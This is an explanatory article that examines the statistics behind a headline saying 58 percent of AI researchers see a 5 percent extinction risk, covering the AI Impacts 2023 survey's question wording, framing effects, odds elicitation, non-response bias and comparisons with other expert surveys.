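# The claim that almost 58 percent of AI researchers see a 5 percent risk of human extinction

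## What the headline said and what the researchers were asked

In January 2024, New Scientist reported that almost 58 percent of AI researchers saw a 5 percent chance of human extinction, or of some other extremely bad outcome, from artificial intelligence. Its headline was blunter: "There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct, say scientists". This wording comes from a notice Case Western Reserve University posted that month about a researcher there who had advised against panic. The news site Semafor reported the same two figures, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the early January headlines as versions of the same story.

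The numbers come from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran in October 2023, after very similar surveys in 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts wrote to people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues for AI research. Five are conferences, of which NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR centre on machine learning, while AAAI and IJCAI cover artificial intelligence more broadly. The sixth is the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. About 15 percent of the people the group reached, 2,778 in all, answered at least one question. Two grant-makers, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid for the work.

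Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) posted the results as a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which was the version in circulation when the headlines appeared. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a revised version under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. The results that matter here are the same in both, though the preprint gives more of the figures to a decimal place. The exact figure behind "almost 58 percent" is 57.8 percent.

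### The outcomes question

AI Impacts asked researchers about the range of outcomes that very advanced AI might bring. Its analysts arrived at the 58 percent afterwards by counting answers to that question, and did not ask anyone whether they saw a 5 percent risk of extinction.

The question depends on the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey asked respondents to ignore work for which being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone would use them. A system that outperformed every programmer and mathematician but could not wire a new house would not meet this definition.

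AI Impacts' own results page, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), shows that respondents next had to assume that "HLMI will at some point exist". Someone who expected HLMI within ten years and someone who doubted that it would ever come therefore both had to answer about a world in which it had arrived. Respondents then had to judge how positive or negative its overall impact on humanity would be "in the long run", with no date specified.

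The researchers answered by entering a probability in each of five boxes, which had to add to 100 percent. The boxes ran from "extremely good", with a rapid increase in human flourishing as the example, through "on balance good", "more or less neutral" and "on balance bad" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reproduces these labels from the 2022 survey, which asked the same question.

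Respondents could not skip this question, and all 2,704 people who saw it answered it. The other 74 had presumably dropped out before reaching it. Requiring an answer removes one possible distortion, because people with no strong view could not opt out, but some of them probably entered numbers they had never thought about before.

A hypothetical respondent might enter 20, 40, 20, 15 and 5 percent, from the best outcome to the worst. This person gives 60 percent to the two good outcomes and 20 percent to the two bad ones, but is still among the 58 percent because of the 5 in the last box. Someone who entered 100 in that box would count the same. If the first respondent had entered 4 instead of 5, the figure would not include them.

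### How the answers were spread

Here is how far up the scale the respondents went on the worst outcome:

| Probability given to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| At least 5% | 57.8% |
| At least 10% | 38% |
| At least 25% | about one in ten |

Most of the people in the headline's 58 percent gave a number higher than 5 percent. Roughly two thirds of them, or 38 percent of all respondents, gave the worst outcome at least a 10 percent chance, and the rest gave an answer between 5 and 10. The other 42 percent of respondents, whom the headline leaves out, gave it less than 5 percent.

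The results also include two kinds of average: the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean, which is the arithmetic average. For the worst outcome, the median was 5 percent and the mean was 9 percent. The mean is higher because a minority of respondents gave high answers. For example, if five people answer 0, 2, 5, 10 and 28 percent, the median is 5 percent, but the 28 raises the mean to 9 percent.

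The median also shows that the majority depends on the words "at least". If the median answer is 5 percent, no more than half of the respondents can have given a higher number, so a reporter who had asked for the share above 5 percent would not have found a majority. At least 7.8 percent of respondents must have written exactly 5, a round number that comes easily to someone who wants to express a small but real chance. This doesn't make the 57.8 percent wrong, but the figure is above one half only because it includes these respondents.

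The other four boxes get much less attention than the fifth. AI Impacts published the averages for all of them:

| Outcome | Invented respondent | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 40% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 9% |

The means add to 100 because each person's answers had to, but the medians add to only 75. The middle answer for one outcome may come from a different person than the middle answer for another, so the medians together don't represent a typical researcher's answers. On average, respondents put 52 percent of their probability on good outcomes and 27 percent on bad ones.

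Most of the respondents behind the 58 percent figure thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones. In the preprint, 68.3 percent of all respondents held that view, and 48.4 percent of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to the worst outcome. Optimists who did so were therefore 33 percent of all respondents, which is more than half of the 58 percent. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an *extremely good* outcome. Overall, 64 percent of respondents gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcomes. When AI Impacts announced the results, it noted that confident optimists and confident pessimists were both rare.

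Nor was the 5 percent new. The median for the worst outcome had been 5 percent in 2016 and again in 2022. What did move was the upper end: between 2022 and 2023 the share of respondents who gave at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent, and the mean fell from 14 to 9. On this question the 2023 respondents were, if anything, a little less alarmed than the ones before them. (The comparison is not perfect, since the 2022 survey drew on only two of the six venues, though Grace and colleagues found that authors from the old and new venues answered much alike.)

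### What changed on the way to the headline

Between the survey and the headline the result lost several qualifications, and the losses do not all push in the same direction.

The headline shortened "at least 5 percent" to "5 percent". This makes the researchers sound less worried than they were, since about two thirds of those who answered at least 5 percent had given 10 percent or more.

The headline reduced the survey's label "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" to human extinction, although New Scientist's sentence kept the other extremely bad outcomes. The label offers extinction only as an example, and a respondent could reasonably have counted a permanent worldwide dictatorship, or a catastrophe that killed a great many people and left survivors. AI Impacts had noticed the problem well before the headlines. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, wrote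 that the levels of badness in the question "seemed ambiguous in retrospect", and for that reason added separate questions that name extinction. The median answers to those questions were 5 or 10 percent, so the headline's wording may have distorted the result less than it appears to, but the 58 percent figure does not come from those questions.

The assumption that HLMI exists disappeared too. For a respondent who is sure that HLMI will come, this changes nothing. For a doubter it matters, because the chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI is the chance that HLMI ever exists multiplied by the chance of such an outcome if it does:

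P(HLMI and extremely bad) = P(HLMI) × P(extremely bad, given HLMI)

Suppose the invented respondent thinks there is a 60 percent chance that anyone will ever build HLMI. The 5 percent in the last box then becomes 0.6 × 0.05, or 3 percent, which is below the headline's threshold. It is hard to say how many respondents would fall below 5 percent this way. Some wrote "never" when the survey asked them for dates, but the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that HLMI would be feasible by 2047, and with no time limit many respondents must have thought it close to certain. The question also leaves out harm from AI systems that fall short of HLMI, so a full estimate of the risk from AI could be higher or lower than the answer in the box.

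Finally, the headline reduced a range of individual guesses to one number and attributed it to "scientists". Two in five respondents gave a figure below 5 percent, and one in ten gave 25 percent or more. A headline based on the mean of the same data would have reported a 9 percent chance.

The researchers' own summaries had already moved partway from the question's wording toward the headline's. AI Impacts kept the "5% or more" in its announcement, but wrote of "advanced AI" leading to "human extinction or similar" and left out the instruction to assume HLMI. The preprint's discussion groups the outcomes question with the three extinction questions and describes the combined result as a majority seeing at least a 5 percent chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. A journalist relying on those passages would have had to read the question itself to see how the headline differed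 from it.

### A count of opinions and the size of a risk

Even with every lost qualification restored, "58 percent of researchers see a 5 percent risk" is a claim about what researchers believe, not about how large the risk is. The 58 percent is a share of people, while the 5 percent is a degree of belief, and each person has their own. The two are easy to confuse. In 2023, AI Impacts warned against a related mistake, which is to read a median of 5 percent as meaning that 5 percent of researchers expect disaster. It means that the researcher in the middle gives disaster a 5 percent chance.

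A survey can establish the claim about researchers by counting answers, subject to the usual doubts about who replied and how they understood the question. Establishing the claim about the risk would also require a reason to think that the researchers' guesses are close to the truth. AI Impacts would have counted the same 57.8 percent in October 2023 whether the real chance of catastrophe was one in a thousand or one in three.

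Grace and colleagues likewise write in the journal version that such predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth". Their respondents are experts in building AI, which is a different skill from forecasting its effects on the world, and they note that specialists in other fields have forecast poorly. The spread of answers is another reason for doubt, since 1 percent and 30 percent cannot both be close to the right answer. Grace and colleagues still consider the guesses useful, because researchers know the technology and have watched it develop, and because the average of many noisy guesses is sometimes close to the right answer even when few of the individual guesses are. Whether the average is close in this case depends partly on how much the answers change when the question is reworded.

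## How the answers change with the wording of the question

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its subject. To look for framing effects, AI Impacts wrote several versions of some questions and randomly assigned each respondent one version. The groups therefore have the same mix of optimists and pessimists, apart from chance. If one group's answers are higher than another's by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference. Comparing two separate surveys can't establish this, because the respondents differ as well as the wording.

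The wording of questions about dates had a large effect on the answers. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to reach a given chance of being feasible, and asked the other half for the chance within a given number of years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, calls the two forms logically equivalent but reports that respondents answered them differently on every prediction question. In 2023, answers to the first form put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 17 years away, and answers to the second put it 34 years away. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even larger difference. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance for every occupation until 2116, although Grace and colleagues point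 out that the first seems to imply the second or come close to it.

Wording doesn't always matter this much. When AI Impacts added an example about biased AI systems to its definition of safety research, respondents' views on how much to prioritize such research hardly changed.

### Three versions of the extinction question

At the end of the survey, each respondent gave a probability for AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question came in three versions:

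| What causes the extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The version with a time limit drew somewhat lower answers than the one without, as it should, because the risk of a catastrophe within a century is only part of the risk of one at any time. If the two means are taken at face value, almost nine tenths of the risk falls within the next hundred years.

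Respondents gave higher probabilities when the question specified loss of control, which is harder to explain. That question describes a narrower event than the first, so its probability cannot be higher. Every catastrophe that results from human inability to control AI is also one that AI causes, but AI can cause a catastrophe without any loss of control. For example, a dictator could do permanent damage with AI systems that obey every order.

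Luck is an unlikely explanation. The answers in the first group had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 23 percentage points, and those in the second had one of 26. The standard error of the gap between the two means, which is roughly the size of gap that luck alone tends to produce, is then:

√(23² / 1,321 + 26² / 661) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

The actual gap is 3.2 percentage points, or about 2.7 standard errors. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred tries. The 2022 survey, with far fewer respondents, also found a higher mean for loss of control, 20.5 percent against 15.7, and the same two medians.

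Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so the inconsistency is between groups that should have held the same views. A likely cause is that "human inability to control" describes a specific way things could go wrong, while "future AI advances" is abstract and sounds positive. People can rate a detailed scenario as more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Some respondents may also have assumed that humans would lose control and estimated how bad things would then get.

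In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues that if the middle respondent gives 5 percent to a catastrophe within a century, the chance of one at any time must be at least 5 percent. The logic is sound for people who answer consistently, but the loss-of-control result is evidence that respondents as a group did not. The rough claim that the middle respondent gives a figure of 5 percent or more holds across the different wordings. But because so many people answer in round numbers, two groups can differ a good deal and still both have a median of 5 percent.

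### Extinction, disempowerment and the worst box

The answers to these questions are also inconsistent with the answers to the outcomes question behind the 58 percent. The worst category in that question should cover other disasters as well as extinction, and the question assumes HLMI, which should raise the probability further. Yet the mean for that category was 9 percent, while the means for the extinction questions ranged from 14.4 to 19.4 percent. This time the same people gave both sets of answers.

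Grace and colleagues note that the medians are close, and therefore suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined were extinction or disempowerment. That is harder to accept given the means, which differ because of the high answers. At least a quarter of respondents gave 19 percent or more on the first extinction question, but only about one in ten gave 25 percent or more on the outcomes question.

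The question format may explain part of the difference. On the outcomes question, a respondent who put 30 percent on disaster had only 70 percent left for the other four boxes. The extinction questions had no such constraint. Decision researchers have also found that people who divide probability among listed categories tend toward equal shares, an effect called partition dependence. An equal share is 20 percent with five boxes and 50 percent with a yes-or-no question. Both formats would then raise small probabilities, but the yes-or-no format would raise them more, which fits the longer tail of high answers to the extinction questions. If so, the 9 percent mean is less inflated than the other mean, but it could still be too high.

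The order of the questions may also have contributed. The outcomes question came early and the extinction questions came at the end, after respondents had spent most of a 16-minute survey thinking about where AI might lead. Respondents all answered them in the same order, so random assignment can't separate the effect of order from the effect of wording. The extinction questions also cover harm from AI systems that fall short of HLMI, which the outcomes question leaves out. To explain the gap by itself, this difference would have to account for more than 5 percentage points even in the version with the lowest mean, which seems a lot to attribute to weaker systems.

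The answers may also be consistent, because some respondents may regard permanent disempowerment as bad but not *extremely* bad. They might see a world in which machines make all the important decisions and people live comfortably as "on balance bad", or even neutral. The mean for "on balance bad" was 18 percent, which is more than enough to cover the gap of about 7 points between 9 and 16.2 percent. If so, a large part of the probability given in answer to the extinction questions is for a future in which humanity survives.

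None of the four questions is about extinction alone. AI Impacts chose broader wording to include futures that effectively end humanity even if some people remain alive. In the *FAQ*, AI Impacts says it is unclear how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low. Some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction, and AI researchers in conversation often seem more concerned about other things. This evidence is thin, but the survey has nothing better, and AI Impacts warns that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary if many participants had something else in mind.

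### Percentages and odds

All four questions ask for a percentage. An experiment that Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in 2023 suggests that this may affect the answers more than any of the differences between the questions.

Karger's team asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5 percent for extinction from any cause and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, the team showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including the chance that a coin lands tails (1 in 2), the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to state each risk as a "1-in-X" chance. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.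 The new median for AI was 600,000 times lower than the original 2 percent, or 1 in 50.

The follow-up changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it's impossible to say how much each contributed. The examples include some very long odds, which may have drawn answers toward them. A percentage scale may instead draw answers toward the whole numbers between 1 and 99. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive a risk stated as a percentage as smaller than the same risk stated as "1 in 20 people", and frequencies are often more useful for chances below 1 percent, where percentages need decimals. A person who wants to convey "possible but very unlikely" might therefore write quite different numbers in the two formats.

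Nobody has shown that rewording the question would shift AI researchers' answers in the same way, and Grace and colleagues suggest that quantitative training may make them less sensitive to wording. The training would have to reduce the effect greatly for their median to stay near 5 percent, because a drop by a factor of only 100 would bring it to 1 in 2,000.

One of AI Impacts' replies is that people whose real guess is a minute fraction of a percent, but who feel obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, not 5. This seems reasonable, but Karger's graduates are a counterexample. Their median for extinction from any cause was exactly 5 percent at first and later fell to 1 in 15 million, which is hard to explain unless many of those who first wrote 5 or more later wrote a tiny number.

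The reply also assumes that a person has a number in mind and then rounds it. The Forecasting Research Institute, the group behind Karger's study, describes a different process in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about its forecasting tournament. The institute writes that people mostly treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight once someone asks about them. On that account, a respondent who answers 5 percent may not be rounding up a smaller number, because they had no number in mind until they were asked.

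AI Impacts also points to people who had thought more about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. If reflection exposed the high percentages as a mistake, these people should have given lower figures. On the extinction questions they gave higher ones, with a median of 9 percent against 5 percent for those who had thought about it little. That counts for something, though worry may lead people to think about AI just as easily as thinking leads them to worry. Nor does a lot of thought about AI necessarily include any practice with long odds. On the outcomes question both groups had a median of 5 percent. (The journal version also reports that 71 percent of those who had thought a lot gave more than 10 percent to the worst outcome. That cannot be right if the group's median was 5.)

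The better reply is that nearly half of the researchers who answered the first extinction question gave at least 10 percent, and answers of 20 or 50 percent are hard to read as clumsy ways of writing almost nothing. It is also unclear whether the odds format brings people closer to the truth. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger reports that experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at 0.004 percent, or 1 in 25,000. That figure is comparatively well grounded because there are historical data on asteroid strikes. The graduates' figure of 1 in 15 million is 600 times smaller, even though it covers all causes.

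The experiment shows that, for people without settled views, the format of the question can change the answer by far more than the difference between 1 percent and 10 percent. It does not show that the true figure is tiny. Karger told 80,000 Hours that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events, and that the estimates could be too high or too low.

### Objections to the premise and the missing mechanism

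Some AI researchers object to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading the survey. He told Scientific American that many of the questions are written from the perspective of people who already see AI as an existential risk. Some require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, which not every researcher accepts. Almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

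The assumption that HLMI will exist is a real problem with how people quote the 58 percent, but it cannot explain the high numbers. The extinction questions had higher mean answers, even though they refer only to "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems" and do not require anyone to assume HLMI. Dietterich's broader complaint is harder to answer. He doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully, and they did not have to justify their numbers.

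Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invites "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" it would come about, and that it is vague about what the imagined AI could do and when. The loss-of-control version of the question is a small test of this complaint, because it names at least a broad mechanism, and its answers were higher. More detail might therefore have produced larger numbers rather than more sober ones. Van Erven is right, however, that respondents may have been estimating different things. Karger's team spent about six months on definitions for its tournament and gave participants about three pages on what counted as an existential catastrophe caused by AI, while AI Impacts gave its respondents one sentence.

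Grace replied in the same article that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them, though not to the exclusion of everything else. This is a fair reason to ask the question, but it does little to show that the answers are precise.

### What researchers mention without a prompt

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers an open-ended question in June and July 2024: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories for each answer. Existential risk came up in 3.4 percent of the answers. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

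Some closely related fears were counted in separate categories. "Alignment and control", which covers worries about whether AI will act in line with human values, accounted for another 4.0 percent, and "disempowerment" for 1.0 percent. Together, the three come to at most 8.4 percent, slightly less than misinformation alone.

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3 percent as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives, and criticise AI Impacts for a framing that leaves no room for other kinds of concern. Their result is good evidence of how respondents rank their worries, but it does not contradict the 58 percent, because people can take a risk seriously even if it is not their greatest worry. The invented respondent who gave the worst outcome a 5 percent chance could name misinformation here without changing their mind, since misinformation is already happening and they think there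 is a 95 percent chance that the disaster never will.

AI Impacts found much the same ranking among its respondents. It asked roughly half of them how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information had the highest share choosing "substantial" or "extreme", at 86 percent. A catastrophe from a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh by the share who chose "extreme".

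The London survey also gives some support to Dietterich's point about assumptions. About half of its respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term the team left undefined, is inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. Doubters therefore seem to worry less, but doubters who answered the outcomes question had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point.

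## Who answered, and what other groups say

Most of the researchers AI Impacts wrote to never replied. If their views differ from those of the researchers who did, the 58 percent figure does not accurately describe the field, however carefully AI Impacts worded its questions. This problem, called non-response bias, is hard to measure because the non-respondents' views are unknown.

### How AI Impacts recruited its respondents

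AI Impacts collected about 21,800 names from the six venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of those addresses, 18,459 worked. The 2,778 people who responded were 15 percent of those with working addresses, and Grace and colleagues report that 95 percent of respondents finished the survey.

AI Impacts first tested whether payment would raise the response rate by offering $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen authors and nothing to another 1,003. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts then offered the money to everyone, including the unpaid group. Payment may also reduce bias, since $50 for about 15 minutes can attract people with no particular interest in the subject.

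The main invitations went out on 15 October 2023, four reminders followed, and the survey closed on 24 October. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. But it named some of the team and their institutions and linked to earlier surveys, so a recipient who knew AI Impacts or looked it up could have guessed that the survey would ask about risk.

A response rate of 15 percent is ordinary for a survey like this. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26 percent but predicts about 10 percent for a survey sent to this many people. AI Impacts points out that the University College London survey had a rate of 4 percent. The results could still be unrepresentative if the 85 percent who didn't respond think differently.

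### The belief that only a handful answered

In the survey, 2,637 people, or 95 percent of all respondents, answered one of the three extinction questions, contrary to a common belief that hardly anyone did. The 58 percent figure comes from the outcomes question, which 2,704 people answered.

AI Impacts attributes the mistake to the random assignment of different versions of the question. Someone who sees only 655 answers to the version about the next 100 years may conclude that three quarters of the respondents skipped it, when they had been given another version.

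The 2022 survey was much smaller, with 738 respondents, of whom 162 answered the loss-of-control version and 149 the general one. A larger share gave up partway, and only 73 percent finished. A random sample of 162 has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points on a share near one half, but its small size doesn't bias the result in either direction. For the 2,704 answers in 2023, the same margin is about 2 points.

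That margin covers only random sampling error. It would be just as small if every pessimist had replied and most optimists had ignored the invitation.

### What the missing answers could change

About 1,563 people gave the worst outcome at least a 5 percent chance, which is 57.8 percent of 2,704. Another 15,755 people had working addresses but did not answer the question. If *q* is the share of them who would have given at least 5 percent, the share among everyone AI Impacts reached is:

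(1,563 + 15,755 × *q*) / 18,459

Nobody knows *q*, but trying different values shows how much depends on it:

| Non-respondents who would have given at least 5% | Share of everyone reached |
| --- | --- |
| None | 8.5% |
| 29% (half the respondents' share) | 33% |
| 49% | 50% |
| 57.8% (the same as respondents) | 57.8% |
| All | 94% |

The first and last rows are implausible limits. The first would require every researcher who saw a 5 percent risk to have answered, along with only 7 percent of the others.

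The middle rows are more useful. Researchers who saw a risk of 5 percent or more would not be a majority if fewer than about 49 percent of the non-respondents would have given such an answer. This would be the case if researchers who saw that much risk responded at a rate of 17 percent and the rest at 12 percent. For the true share to be a third, the rates would have to be about 26 and 9 percent, making the first group almost three times as likely to answer. A modest bias could therefore remove the majority, but only a very large one could make these researchers a small minority.

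### Evidence on who stayed away

People who dislike the topic could have quit when they reached it, but few did. AI Impacts calculates that even if the people who dropped out or skipped the extinction questions were the least concerned, the median would still be 5 percent. It also argues that if many researchers had avoided the survey because they expected questions about extinction, more of those who started it would have quit when they reached those questions. That is reasonable, although people who were already ten minutes into the survey had a good reason to finish it, because it paid $50.

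Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 answered nothing. They could see the first three pages, and the third mentions human extinction. AI Impacts thinks many left before reaching that page, and some were presumably just busy. But if all 492 would have given less than 5 percent, including them would lower the 58 percent figure to 49 percent. At least one person, Dietterich, read the questions and then declined for reasons connected with the subject.

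In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they had not taken part. Only twelve used it, and two of them said they had declined partly to prevent what they thought such research would lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down. From this, AI Impacts takes 10 percent as a rough figure for the share of non-respondents with this motive, though it thinks the true share is probably lower. Twelve volunteers are far too few to establish that figure. If 10 percent did have this motive, all of them would have put the risk below 5 percent, and the other non-respondents think like the respondents, then 53 percent of everyone the survey reached would put the risk at 5 percent or more.

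Grace says that people who work on AI safety were probably more likely to respond, and that a handful wrote in to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. But only 10.3 percent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, an option described as "This has been a particular interest of mine". Even if all of them gave the worst outcome at least 5 percent, the share among the remaining respondents would be 53 percent.

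Grace and colleagues count 1,113 respondents, or two in five, who had thought about these impacts at least "a lot", which the survey explained as enough to have their own views. (The count comes from the same table as the impossible 71 percent, so it may not be exact.) This group is larger than the 10.3 percent with a particular interest in the topic. The 10.3 percent is a fair ceiling on the share of safety specialists, but the other respondents were not necessarily new to the topic.

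A better test looks only at respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about AI risk, meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median on the extinction questions was still 5 percent, so a strong interest in AI risk doesn't explain that result. However, these people also chose to respond. They may have done so for the $50, while other researchers with equally little interest saw the words "future of AI progress" and deleted the email. The test can't show how uninterested researchers who didn't reply would have answered.

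The name on the invitation also seems to have made little difference. In 2022 Grace tried different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Before AI Impacts sent the later reminders, response rates were 8 to 9 percent with every logo. Grace changed other parts of the email at the same time, so this was not a careful experiment.

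### Women, Asia and industry

For 369 people who responded and 589 who did not, the team looked up public information such as gender, region, citations and employer. This is the only direct comparison between the two groups, and it turned up several differences:

- Women were 66 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- People working in industry were 61 percent as common.
- Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average person invited.
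- For people in Asia the figure was 84 percent.

Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, so their lower response rate may have raised the figure. The effect can't be large, because women were only about one in ten of both respondents and non-respondents. If they were 8 percent of respondents and 12 percent of non-respondents, which fits these findings, giving them their proper weight would lower the 58 percent by about two points, even on the unrealistic assumption that no woman in the sample put the risk at 5 percent or more.

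If the shortage of answers from Asia affected the results at all, it would have lowered the risk estimates rather than raised them. On the extinction questions, respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for those from North America and Europe. The outcomes question showed no such gap, and the medians for industry and academia were also both 5 percent.

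These checks are reassuring about the traits the team could look up, since gender and employer had little to do with the answers. But the gaps in response rates are still larger than the gap between 17 and 12 percent that would be enough to remove the majority. Opinions about AI risk determine the answers, and nobody can look those up for people who didn't reply.

### The venues, the inbox and the funders

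Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey. "I generally just don't respond to e-mails from people I don't know," she told Scientific American. She guessed that the survey would attract people with fewer emails to answer or a stronger wish to be heard, and therefore more junior people.

On citations Mitchell was right about who responds, as the 69 percent shows. Whether it changes the result depends on how seniority is measured. Among authors with at least 1,000 citations, 59 percent gave the worst outcome at least a 5 percent chance, slightly more than in the full sample. Among those with long careers the share was lower:

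| Time in current field | Gave at least 5% to "extremely bad" |
| --- | --- |
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| 5 years or more | 54.4% |
| 10 years or more | 51.4% |
| 20 years or more | 48.0% |

Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect, which is fair in the sense that experienced researchers don't dismiss the risk. But in the most experienced group, just under a majority saw a 5 percent risk, so a survey that reached more of them might have produced a lower overall figure.

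Mitchell's other objection is about whom AI Impacts invited. AI Impacts had expanded from two venues to six, partly in response to complaints that its earlier samples were too small to represent the field. Mitchell noted that it still left out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on the ethics of AI. The similar answers from authors at the old and new venues don't resolve this objection, because all six venues publish mainly technical work. People who study discrimination or surveillance by existing systems might rank extinction lower, or might be gloomier about AI in general, but there is no way to tell from the survey.

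Some researchers also distrust the survey because of its funding. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which both back the causes of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Many of its supporters regard AI as a threat to human survival. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has studied the movement's campaigns on AI, told Scientific American that some people in the field think effective altruism's focus on existential risk comes at the expense of other issues.

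Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and that opinions within AI Impacts vary more than people think. In its later reply, AI Impacts says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please any one funder. It adds that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 reducing non-response bias just to end up obliged to create some.

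The team registered its analysis in advance and published the full questions and anonymized answers, so anyone can check the 57.8 percent figure. This makes it unlikely that the funders influenced the count. They could more plausibly have influenced the choice of subject, since a group with other sponsors might never have asked 2,700 people about extinction. The public record doesn't show whether the funders had that influence.

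### How other groups answered

In 2019 a different team, Baobao Zhang and colleagues, surveyed a different sample. They wrote to 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (20 percent) took part. They asked about the same five outcomes, and according to Grace and colleagues, the median estimate for the worst one was 2 percent.

This result is the hardest to reconcile with the headline, because a median of 2 percent means that a majority cannot have answered 5 percent or more. AI Impacts found a median of 5 percent among researchers who had published at the same two conferences, both in 2016 and in 2022. If opinion really changed, it fell and then recovered within six years. Differences in who responded, or in the questions that came before this one, seem at least as likely to explain the gap. The difference of opinion between 2 and 5 percent is small, but it determines whether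 a newspaper can write that "most" researchers see a 5 percent risk.

Other groups have answered related questions:

| Group | Year | People | What they estimated | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authors at two venues (AI Impacts) | 2022 | 559 | Extremely bad outcome, given HLMI | 5% |
| Authors at two venues (Zhang) | 2019 | 524 | Extremely bad outcome, given HLMI | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 88 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
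| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | part of a group of 59 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| General existential-risk experts in the same tournament | 2022 | 15 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

Ezra Karger's team ran the tournament, and superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters and AI experts gave lower estimates than the survey respondents partly because their question was narrower. It covered only extinction by a set date and was not conditional on HLMI existing. The experts' 3 percent is also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.5 to 10 percent, so it is compatible with what AI Impacts found.

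The difference between the superforecasters and the AI experts is harder to dismiss, because both groups answered the same question. The experts' median was eight times the superforecasters'. Either people who know AI see a danger that good forecasters miss, or people who choose to work on AI tend to overrate its importance. The numbers fit both explanations equally well.

The safety leaders were attending a summit on existential risk, and the table includes the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers. Many of them work on reducing this risk, so it would be surprising if they thought it small. Their answers are mainly useful as a contrast, because a sample made up mostly of such people would probably have a median closer to 25 percent than to 5 percent.

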